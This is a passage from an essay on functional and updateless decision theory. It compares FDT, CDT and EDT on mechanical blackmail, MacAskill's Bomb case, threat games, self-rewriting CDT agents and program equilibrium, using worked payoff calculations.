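The other idea behind UDT concerns what changes when an agent imagines choosing differently. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Both display 7336, though neither causes the other to do so. But it makes little sense to imagine one working calculator giving a different answer while the other stays the same, because both answers depend on the same arithmetic. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and one could have been green while the other stayed pink.

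An FDT agent thinks of its own decision as the result of a calculation. A good predictor has to do the same calculation, or something close to it, to find out what the agent will do. The agent therefore imagines her prediction changing along with its own choice. It chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[U | do(my decision procedure gives *a* when the input is *x*)].

This differs from the CDT formula in two ways. First, a CDT agent imagines a different physical act and keeps the prediction fixed, while an FDT agent imagines a different output from its decision procedure, along with changes in everything that depends on that output. Second, a CDT agent holds fixed the fact that a letter came, while an FDT agent uses the letter only to tell which output to consider, namely the procedure's response to a letter.

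With the letter in his hand, the FDT agent imagines his procedure producing each answer. If it outputs "pay", the blackmailer foresaw this and started the program, and he loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she foresaw that and never started the program, so he loses nothing. He therefore refuses. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she never sends him a letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the FDT agent believes anything false about physics, though he may seem to believe he can change the past. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can also take only one act, and he still has to imagine taking others to compare them. Every theory of choice requires the agent to imagine things that won't happen, and the theories differ over which things. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the CDT agent imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake, while the FDT agent imagines not having received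 the letter he is holding.

MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causation, which they call logical. Under logical causation, changing one program's choice also changes the choice of an identical program elsewhere, whereas under physical causation the other program is unaffected. They vary updatelessness and the notion of causation independently, which gives six theories, and compare these on three problems. In the original Newcomb's problem, only ordinary CDT takes both boxes.

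When both boxes are transparent, the agent can see the million dollars. The predictor put the money there only if it expected the agent to take one box on seeing it. The remaining problem is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Theory | Both boxes transparent | Against a twin |
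|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Defects |
| EDT | Takes both | Cooperates |
| FDT with updating | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one | Defects |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one | Cooperates |
| FDT | Takes one | Cooperates |

Mechanical Blackmail resembles the transparent boxes because the agent sees what the predictor has done before he chooses. Updatelessness is therefore enough to make him refuse, and an updateless CDT agent also refuses in the stock-market case.

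Soares and Fallenstein devised another case, retro blackmail, in which updateless CDT isn't enough. The researcher copies the agent's original source code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. He uses the old code to predict what the agent will do, including how it will use that chance. An agent that counts only physical effects sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, because nothing it does now can alter the copy. If it is sure that the researcher will expect it to pay, the rewrite would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten this way. An agent that uses logical causation reasons that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, so it rewrites itself to refuse and never faces the virus.

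Nobody has a complete account of logical causation. A CDT agent can, in principle, learn what causes what by experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no comparable method for discovering which things depend on the output of a decision procedure, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Logic determines a procedure's output on a given input, so imagining a different output means imagining something as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to 3159.

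Soares and Fallenstein examine an attempt to avoid the problem by having the agent search for mathematical proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, which in the retro blackmail are 0, −100 and −150, in millions of dollars. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a proof that some policy would lead to it. There is a proof that refusing leads to a loss of 0 and no proof that paying does, so the agent refuses.

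This works in simple cases, but it can't handle outcomes that are merely probable. It can also reach absurd conclusions, because in logic a false assumption implies everything. If the method is asked to advise a simple program that always picks the worst of three options, it can prove that the program won't pick the middle one, and so it can also prove that picking the middle one would bring the best possible result. FDT and UDT are therefore still partly informal. MacDermott and colleagues note that this makes it hard to say exactly how the two differ, although both seem to aim at the same kind of dependence.

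### How good the prediction has to be

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a target who would refuse never gets a letter, so no such target ever faces the choice that the story describes. It is harder to say what a target should do when the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes and sends a letter to someone who would refuse.

The threat game gives convenient numbers. Paying costs the target 10, and refusing a threat costs him 50, assuming that the punishment always follows. Suppose a predictor of accuracy *a* threatens only the people it expects to pay. It threatens someone who would pay with probability *a*, so paying costs 10*a* on average. It threatens someone who would refuse only by mistake, with probability 1 − *a*, so refusing costs 50(1 − *a*) on average. Refusing is the better policy if

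50(1 − *a*) < 10*a*,

which is true when *a* is greater than 5/6.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.5 |

At 50 per cent accuracy, the predictor does no better than a coin toss, so the target's policy has no effect on whether he faces a threat, and he should pay. At 90 per cent, he loses on average only about half as much by refusing as by paying, even though he occasionally loses 50.

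In general, let *c* be the cost of paying and *h* the harm from refusing. Let *t*₁ be the chance of a threat for someone who would pay and *t*₀ the chance for someone who would refuse. Refusing is the better policy if *h* × *t*₀ is less than *c* × *t*₁, or equivalently if

*t*₀/*t*₁ < *c*/*h*.

So the greater the harm is relative to the loss from giving in, the more reliably the threatener has to leave refusers alone for refusing to be the better policy. In the threat game, *c*/*h* is 1/5. In the Mechanical Blackmail it is only 1/1,000, so even a very good predictor may not be accurate enough. If the blackmailer predicts both payers and refusers correctly 99 per cent of the time, paying costs $990 on average and refusing costs $10,000, so an FDT agent would pay.

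Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always threatens people who would pay and threatens refusers only by mistake. If she makes that mistake 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses. The break-even rate is 0.1 per cent. (Their example of a rate at which the agent pays, 0.011 per cent, looks like a slip for 0.11 per cent, because at the lower rate refusing would cost only $110.)

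They accept that the rare refuser who does get a letter should still refuse to pay $1,000, even though he knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that he is about to lose $1,000,000. Critics find this absurd. The defence, which Gauthier gave for nuclear retaliation in 1984, is that the agent is acting on the policy with the best prospects. Under the test Gauthier adopted ten years later, this refuser should give in, because he will end up far worse off than if he had never had the policy.

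FDT still recommends paying some blackmailers. If a blackmailer starts her program against everybody without predicting their answers, *t*₀ equals *t*₁, and a policy of refusing doesn't prevent any threats. The FDT agent then pays, as a CDT agent would.

Refusers also can't count on the threatener giving up. Suppose the threatener in the threat game predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, gains 10 from each payer it threatens and loses 2 on each refuser it threatens by mistake. If a share *r* of the population would pay, it makes 9*r* − 0.2(1 − *r*) per person on average, which is a profit whenever *r* is above about 2 per cent. A few payers can therefore be enough to keep the threatener making threats, and refusers will sometimes receive one by mistake.

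### A letter that is only evidence

A message can demand money and mention a disaster without threatening anything. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse. The letter explains all this.

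| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter | No letter |
| Termites | No letter | Letter |

An EDT agent who gets the letter pays because, given the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound and refusing would prove that it has termites. But paying has no effect on termites, so a homeowner who would pay gets them exactly as often as one who would refuse, and she also loses $1,000 whenever there are none.

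In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. An agent that refuses to pay loses $0.6 million on average, all from scandals. An agent that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, because it also sends the money in the 99.6 per cent of cases where there is no scandal.

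CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay when they receive the termite letter, but for different reasons. The CDT agent sees that paying has no effect on termites. The FDT agent sees that its policy affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites. In the Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, the target's policy determines whether the blackmailer starts the program, so an FDT agent refuses in order to prevent any danger of publication.

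### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

The idea in academic philosophy closest to updateless reasoning is a rule that Christopher Meacham proposed in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Under this rule, an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act beforehand, if it had been able to. The target of the Mechanical Blackmail would have bound himself to refuse before the blackmailer made her prediction, so he should refuse even though he never bound himself. MacDermott and colleagues regard Meacham's approach of choosing the best policy as almost the same idea as Dai's approach of declining to update.

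Meacham's rule differs from the earlier proposals for making oneself carry out a policy even when doing so leaves one worse off. McClennen's resolute chooser sticks to a plan because she adopted it, and Kavka's government had to form an intention before the attack. A follower of Meacham's rule works out what he would have chosen and does it, so he needs no earlier plan or intention and may never have thought about blackmail until the letter arrived.

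The rule also answers the objection that a rational agent would reconsider once a threat had been made. When Gauthier's government reconsidered after the attack, it asked which disposition was best from then on. An updateless agent asks what would have looked best beforehand, so it reaches the same answer as before. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim for FDT. Even after receiving the letter, an FDT agent does not want to become a CDT agent just long enough to pay, because it expects that an agent inclined to do so would receive more letters.

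Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Lewis and Parfit would reject this step, because they thought that a policy worth adopting can lead to irrational acts. The inference therefore needs other support, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the main support is that agents who reason their way get more of what they want.

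Yudkowsky and Soares also try to weaken the opposing intuition with a story adapted from Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers him a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Many people think the traveller should pay once he is safe. But most also think that someone who sees two full boxes should take both, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure. In each, a predictor provides something worth $1,000,000 only to people who would afterwards give up $1,000. If people judge the cases differently because one involves a rescue, their intuitions aren't a reliable guide to rational choice.

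That is a fair point about the boxes and the desert, but it is weaker when applied to blackmail. The traveller who pays has received his life in exchange, as Gauthier's farmer received help with his harvest. The refuser who gets a letter by mistake has received nothing from the blackmailer and is about to lose $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares set aside cases like Gauthier's demon by restricting their claim about results to what they call fair problems, in which the result depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals, but they haven't found a satisfactory formal definition of fairness.

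### FDT agents in an evolving population

Noah Topper, in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested the claim about results by letting simulated agents compete. Successful agents were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. In each generation, one per cent of the population reproduced, one per cent died, and a further 0.1 per cent switched to a random type.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. Two players who cooperated got 7 each, and two who defected got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected (as CDT recommends in a single game), and a third followed FDT. Before each game, every player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90 per cent of the time.

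The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated that they had met another FDT agent, and defected otherwise. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 points per game, compared with 6.1 for the CDT agents and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators. They eventually took over the population. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, cooperating was not worthwhile, so FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win when the signal was right about 65 per cent of the time. They also took over when they started as a small minority, but only because random switching kept adding to their numbers. Without it, CDT agents kept their majority of about nine to one.

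The second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Topper also treats as equivalent to the rescue in the desert. When the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time and the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000, FDT agents took over quickly, even if the population began with none. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and a random accuracy above 50 per cent, and FDT agents quickly dominated in three of them.

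In the third game, each player tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents did better at first and ended up as about 78 per cent of the population. Topper had programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, and he admits this was a rather shallow model of how they would reason.

The simulation shows that FDT agents can spread when others can predict their behavior accurately enough, but it doesn't show that each of their choices is rational. Reproduction depended on total winnings over many games, so the simulation rewarded good policies by design. A CDT agent could accept every result and still say that an agent looking at two full boxes does better to take both.

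Topper also didn't include a game with threats, but the formula for the threat game suggests what would happen in one. If predictors with 90 per cent accuracy made the threats, refusers would lose 5 on average and payers 9, so refusers would spread. At 80 per cent accuracy, payers would lose less than refusers and would spread instead.

### The program that no one can stop

In all these blackmail cases, the target makes the last decision. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer decides whether to start the program, but she has no choices after that. If she has misjudged her target and he refuses to pay, the program publishes the information and they each lose $1,000,000.

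Suppose instead that she could stop the program at any time. If the target refuses, letting the program run would cost her $1,000,000 and gain her nothing, assuming she has no other targets to impress. If she judges that act on its own, she stops the program. A CDT target who knows this refuses from the start, just as the last rival opens his shop although the chain store has threatened a price war. He doesn't need FDT to resist her, because the threat is a bluff. The original target had reason to pay only because the blackmailer had made herself unable to stop the program.

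We therefore can't simply reverse the argument for refusing to show that the blackmailer should let the program run. A target's policy of refusing works by preventing threats, which leaves him nothing to pay, whereas a blackmailer's policy of never relenting, like the punishing policy in the threat game, works only if it makes more targets pay. If this target would have paid a blackmailer he knew to be unrelenting, her policy might have been worth having, but then his refusal means he either misjudged her or had a policy of his own.

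## The bomb in the box, where the better policy ends in a known loss

An FDT agent that receives a blackmail letter by mistake refuses to pay, even though it knows refusing will ruin it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects to FDT with a starker case of the same kind, which he calls Bomb.

A person has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and whoever takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the person to find out which box he would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted he would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she wrote a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The person has a happy life. He is the last person in the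 universe, and nobody will ever predict his choices again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, since the bomb is in Left whatever he does. FDT recommends taking Left. The ordinary reasons for sticking to a policy don't apply, because he has no reputation to protect and won't face another predictor.

### Why FDT takes the box with the bomb

An FDT agent in his place considers what follows from each output of his decision procedure, as he would with a blackmail letter. If the procedure outputs Right, the simulation did too, so there is a bomb in Left and he pays $100. If it outputs Left, the simulation almost certainly did too, so Left is empty and he takes it for free.

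Suppose he values his life at *V* dollars. With a policy of taking Left, he dies only when the predictor errs, so the average cost is *V*/10²⁴ dollars. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Left is the better policy unless *V* is above 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If he values his life at $10 million, the average cost of Left is far less than a trillionth of a cent.

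This result depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy. For someone who values his life at $10 million, Right becomes the better policy once the chance of finding a bomb despite a policy of taking Left is above one in 100,000. A slight suspicion beforehand that the predictor was less reliable than advertised would be enough to favor Right. One commenter on MacAskill's critique similarly argued that a person who saw the bomb would more likely have been misinformed about the predictor than have encountered one of its rare errors. But MacAskill can rule out such doubts by stipulation, and FDT then recommends Left.

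The answer also depends on what the simulated person saw. Another commenter noted that if the simulation showed an empty Left box, the simulated person would have taken it, so a real person who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Under UDT, he should then take Right too, because his policy can be to take Left if that box is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. The dispute arises only if the predictor simulated his response to seeing the bomb.

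In that version, some defenders of FDT say that he can't tell whether he is the real person or the simulation. If he is the simulation, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives two replies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious person knows he isn't the simulation. And a simulated person who cared only about himself would have no reason to save somebody else $100.

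### Certain losses

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When a person knows what situation he is in and exactly what each option would bring him, he "should choose the action that maximises utility". The person in Bomb knows that Right costs $100 and Left kills him, so by this principle he should take Right. MacAskill adds that if nobody is completely certain of anything, a similar principle would cover cases of near certainty.

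Schwarz makes the same complaint with his case of the person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer predicts extremely well but not infallibly, so even an FDT agent might receive the demand. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. Even if she is that accurate, Schwarz thinks her accuracy has no bearing on what the person should do now, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

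Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, compares the person in Bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Losing doesn't show that the bet was unwise. Demski thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it, and that we should judge a policy by its average result across everything that could have happened.

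But the gambler has no decision left to make, whereas the person in Bomb can still take Right. A gambler who could cancel his bet after seeing a losing roll would cancel it.

Defenders of FDT reply that someone who would refuse to pay after losing a bet misses out on some good bets. Suppose a predictor offers someone a bet on a fair coin. He wins $2 if he calls it correctly and owes $1 if he doesn't, but nobody enforces the bet. The predictor pays out only if she expects he would have paid after losing. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average. A follower of Guaranteed Payoffs would keep his dollar after losing, so the predictor never pays him, and he gains nothing. MacAskill could accept this arithmetic and still hold that paying after a loss is a mistake, just as Lewis thought a deterrent intention could be useful without making retaliation rational.

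MacAskill also objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities. In his example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but prefers hummus after tasting both, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that even before the tasting, the best policy was to choose whichever sandwich one turned out to prefer. Updateless agents do respond to what they learn. They choose differently from other agents in cases like Bomb because somebody else has already acted on a prediction of that response.

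### When the benefit has already arrived

Bentham's Bulldog adds a case in which the person already has the benefit of the policy. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time wakes a person only if she predicts that, thirty years later, he will painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. One person wakes and lives happily for thirty years. FDT recommends that he cut off his leg, because a person with that policy is much more likely to be woken. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, since by then the person is certainly awake.

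In Schwarz's version, Procreation, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child. A CDT agent in his position would stay childless and live a better life.

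Guaranteed Payoffs rules out all these choices, but Gauthier's 1994 test distinguishes between them. The man who cuts off his leg is better off than if he had never woken, just as Gauthier's farmer is better off for exchanging help with his neighbour. The person who takes the bomb has gained nothing from his policy and loses his life because of it. Someone could therefore think it rational to give something up in return for a benefit already received and still reject FDT's advice in Bomb.

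### Whether FDT gives definite advice

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the more basic problem with FDT is that it doesn't recommend anything. An FDT agent has to know what else would be different if its decision procedure gave an output that it logically couldn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an open problem, but the critics doubt it has a solution. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in a leading philosophy journal, presents a version of FDT that relies on the same kind of counterfactual.

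MacAskill argues that the closest world in which a sum comes out differently might be one without atoms, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. Schwarz asks whether an agent that imagines a different output for one problem should hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If it doesn't, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in some other situation.

The difficulty arises even in Newcomb's problem. A predictor's model of an agent is usually similar to the agent's own decision procedure, but not identical. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about whether the model's output would also change in an impossible world where the procedure's output was different.

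An obvious repair is to ask what the agent would believe about the predictor if it learned its own procedure's output. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose a gene inclines people to take both boxes, and the predictor checks for the gene. An agent that learned it was going to take one box would think it probably lacked the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box. FDT was supposed to ignore such correlations. Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't help, because a computer program could do the checking.

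FDT also needs to identify when two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same answers in a different notation if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks only our interpretation settles which algorithm it runs. On a loose enough interpretation, some process in the American economy might match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

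Pragmatic FDT, a variant that appeared in July 2026, tries to avoid both questions. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes elsewhere that match its own decision-making once inputs and outputs are relabelled, as the two calculators match once the minus signs are reversed. It must establish a match by ordinary means, such as inspecting code, testing many inputs or checking a predictor's record. It weighs each possible match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if acting on the match has a higher expected value. No one has found such a match between a person's mind and the American economy, so the agent ignores that possibility.

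This is less ambitious than FDT. Two agents in the same situation may reach different decisions because one is better at finding matches, and an agent that finds none behaves as CDT recommends. It also implies that many predictors give the agent no reason to depart from CDT. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. The agent cannot match any decision it makes with its nationality, so it takes both boxes.

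The objection has less force in Bomb because the predictor ran a simulation, and a simulation is about the easiest kind of match to establish. Demski also points out that the case doesn't require impossible suppositions. We can model it as a one-player game in which chance decides whether the predictor errs, and compare the two policies' average results, as UDT does. CDT's recommendation corresponds to subgame perfection, the requirement that ruled out the chain store's price wars. So even if FDT remains undefined, critics have to explain why the person shouldn't follow the better policy.

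### A price worth paying, or a promise to oneself

Pragmatic FDT's defence of the choice in Bomb treats the case as a ransomware attack. Like the blackmailer with her program, the extortionist attacks only companies that he expects to pay, here $100 to recover their data. Once in a trillion trillion times, he misjudges a company that would refuse. That company loses its data by refusing to pay, but the same policy protected it in every other case.

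The comparison makes the policy easier to understand because companies do have reasons to refuse ransoms. One is that other criminals may hear about the refusal, but Bomb rules out any effect like that. A company attacked by mistake, with no future attackers to discourage, would still have to choose between losing its data and losing $100. Defenders of the policy concede that they are judging the policy while critics are judging the single unlucky case, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right.

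Under commitment theory, another proposal from July 2026, taking Left in Bomb need not be rational. Almost everyone agrees that a person should, if he can, bind himself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who predicts his answer. Under commitment theory, he should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound himself to do. In Bomb he then takes Left out of loyalty to his past self, even though the act may be irrational. Its recommendations are the same as FDT's, but here they are advice about when to make one's later self act irrationally. This is close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

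The proposal also raises Kavka's question of whether anyone can form such an intention just by deciding to. Its analogy for the commitment is resolving to get up early, which often works. But getting out of bed is a much smaller sacrifice than burning to death, and the proposal leaves open whether people could keep the commitment in Bomb.

A commitment also can't help someone who never made it. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) gives the example of an artificial agent that somebody blackmails the moment it is created, before it can make any commitments. The post argues that FDT's advice to refuse makes sense there only on some unusual view of reality. On such a view, refusing might improve what happens in other branches of reality or make the agent's present situation impossible, or the agent might be identical with an abstract computation that determines whether the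 blackmail occurs. The post treats these views sympathetically but argues that defenders of FDT should state them openly. It quotes Nate Soares as accepting that being wrong about metaphysics would be a valid objection to his position, but that violating Guaranteed Payoffs would not.

MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately, each by its own consequences, a view he calls global CDT. It recommends taking Right in Bomb, because that act has the better consequences. It can also recommend that someone become the kind of person who would take Left, if a predictor hasn't yet examined them. On this view, the two recommendations don't conflict, because a disposition can be worth having even if the act it leads to isn't rational. Demski replies that CDT then often favours adopting a different decision procedure, while FDT favours itself. MacAskill doesn't consider this a defect,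 since a standard for judging acts needn't be the best method for making decisions.

### The threatener's bomb

A threatener can face much the same choice as the person in Bomb. In the threat game, the threatener gains 10 from a payment and loses 2 by punishing a refuser. If the target predicts the threatener's response to a refusal with 99 per cent accuracy, and pays only when it expects punishment, a threatener that would punish gains 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 2 in the remaining case, for an average of 9.88. A threatener that would relent gains 10 only when the target wrongly expects punishment, for an average of 0.1.

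Punishing is clearly the better policy. But when a target refuses, the threatener knows that it will lose 2 by punishing and nothing by relenting. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, it should relent, for the same reason that the person in Bomb should take Right. Anyone who rejects FDT's recommendation in Bomb on that ground also has to reject punishment here, even though the loss is far smaller, because the principle doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

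Someone might reject the advice in Bomb only because death is too great a loss. Gauthier's later theory takes a similar view, since it allows small losses from a policy that has been beneficial overall. But a threatener whose only target ignores it has gained nothing to offset the loss from carrying out the threat, so by Gauthier's test it should back down too.

Accepting FDT's advice in Bomb isn't enough to justify punishment, because punishing must also be a good policy. In Bomb, the predictor's choice follows the person's policy almost perfectly. Targets of real threats may instead guess from a general impression of threateners, much as the predictor in the nationality example guesses from where people come from. A policy of punishing then gains an individual threatener nothing, as in the threat game when a bluffer would have collected just as many payments. It also gains nothing against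 targets that ignore all threats.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure might seem able to escape these disputes, since it would often have good reason to stop following CDT. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, such an agent could raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010 by binding itself before the prediction to take only the million-dollar box whenever that box is full. This commitment causes the predictor to put the million there.

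A CDT threatener would do the same for the same reason. Suppose it rewrites itself on Monday to punish anyone who refuses, and a target reads the new code on Tuesday. The rewrite causes the target to expect punishment and so makes payment more likely, which makes rewriting rational under CDT in the same way as Schelling's deposit. If the target refuses anyway, the threatener punishes it and loses 2, even if no one will ever find out, because it no longer judges each act separately.

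Soares and Fallenstein show that the timing matters. Their example is a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with a payoff of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Before the copying, the agent has reason to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and sees no advantage in rewriting itself, so both agents defect. Its aims are the same, but it can no longer cause the copy's behaviour to change.

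Such a rewrite produces an agent known as Son of CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that in Newcomb's problem, this agent takes one box if the predictor examined it, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out from that what its successor would do. Any agents it creates keep the same cutoff. A person's later commitments have a similar limit. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor who relied on someone's DNA at birth. CDT recommends that this person take both boxes, no matter how early in life they consider the problem.

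The rewrite matters only if it could have influenced the prediction, and the date alone doesn't settle that. If a target decides on Wednesday after reading a copy of the threatener's code from Sunday, Monday's rewrite can't influence that decision any more than it could influence one made on Sunday. For the same reason, the researcher in retro blackmail couldn't be influenced.

A CDT threatener therefore has no reason to include earlier refusers in its new policy. Suppose 100 people chose before the rewrite and 40 refused. The threatener would lose 80 by punishing those 40 and would gain no extra payments from the original 100. It might still punish them if later targets would hear about it and take its threats more seriously, but this would be ordinary reputation-building, like the chain store's early price wars. It doesn't need to build a reputation this way if later targets can read the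 new code.

An FDT or UDT agent has no such cutoff, and can treat a choice made long before it existed as depending on its decision procedure, if the person who made the choice predicted that procedure accurately enough. A policy of punishing refusers might then have been worth having, even though the agent never had a chance to commit to it in advance.

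## Two programs that can read each other's code

In Mechanical Blackmail, the target has a policy and the blackmailer adapts to it. When a CDT threatener rewrites itself before meeting a target, the target adapts instead. If both sides choose policies, neither can count on the other to adapt. Game theorists study this situation by imagining that each party writes a program to act for it and that each program can read the other's code.

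### Three programs against two

In the threat game, a payment transfers 10 from the target to the threatener, while a punishment lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and the target's by 50. Suppose the threatener can submit a program that never threatens, one that bluffs, or one that threatens and punishes every refusal. The target can submit a program that always refuses, or one that reads the threatener's program and pays only if that program would punish a refusal. Each cell of the table lists the threatener's payoff first.

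| Threatener's program | Target always refuses | Target pays only a punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Never threatens | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bluffs | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatens and punishes | −2, −50 | 10, −10 |

A pair of programs is stable if it forms a Nash equilibrium. Successful extortion, in the bottom right cell, is stable. The threatener would give up its gain of 10 if it switched to any other program, and the target would lose 50 instead of 10 if it always refused. The target pays, so the threatener never has to punish it.

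Refusal is also stable, as long as nobody tests it. If the target always refuses, the threatener makes no threats, since punishing would lower its payoff by 2. A threatener that bluffs does equally well, because bluffing doesn't change its payoff.

The threatener carries out an ignored threat only in the bottom left cell, where a punisher meets a target that always refuses. That pair of programs isn't stable. If each party correctly expects the other's program, the threatener could save 2 by not punishing and the target could save 40 by paying.

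The threatener prefers extortion and the target prefers untested refusal, and the table gives no reason to expect either outcome over the other. Being able to read the other side's code can be a disadvantage. Suppose the threatener adds a fourth program, which reads the target's code and threatens only targets that would pay a punisher. This program does at least as well as the other three against either of the target's programs. But a target that knows it faces this program should always refuse, because the threatener will then leave it alone. Refusing doesn't prevent the threat when the threatener punishes without reading the target's code, so the threatener may do better not to read it.

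### Targets that look alike

A policy-level threatener does carry out ignored threats when it can't tell payers from refusers. Suppose it faces 100 targets. Thirty would pay a threatener that punishes refusal, 70 would always refuse, and none would pay a bluffer. More than one sixth of the targets would pay a punisher, so by the earlier inequality the punishing policy is worthwhile. The threatener threatens everyone, collects 300 and spends 140 punishing the refusers.

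| How well the threatener can tell payers from refusers | Payers it threatens | Refusers it punishes | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 | 70 | 160 |
| Right 90 per cent of the time | 27 | 7 | 256 |
| Perfectly | 30 | 0 | 300 |

The threatener predicts with 90 per cent accuracy who will pay, and threatens only those it expects to pay. It makes more money this way, but it still threatens seven refusers by mistake, and its policy is to punish them. The 27 payers pay because they can see that its program makes no exceptions.

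If only ten of the 100 targets would pay, a threatener that can't tell payers from refusers would lose 80 by threatening everyone, so it threatens nobody. A threatener that predicts with 90 per cent accuracy would threaten nine payers and nine refusers and earn 72. An imperfect predictor may therefore carry out threats in a population that a less informed threatener wouldn't threaten at all.

A refuser that the threatener can't identify loses 50, while a payer loses 10, but its refusal may still help others. With 17 payers, threatening everyone earns the threatener 4, but with 16 it loses 8 and the threats stop. A refusal that reduces the number of payers from 17 to 16 therefore protects all 100 targets. If at least 17 payers remain, the refuser just loses 40 more than it would by paying. Targets that could make a binding agreement would all agree to refuse. FDT targets might not need an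 agreement if at least 84 of them ran the same decision procedure, because each would treat its own decision to refuse as determining the others' decisions too.

### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz gave the general theory of such programs in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between these programs.

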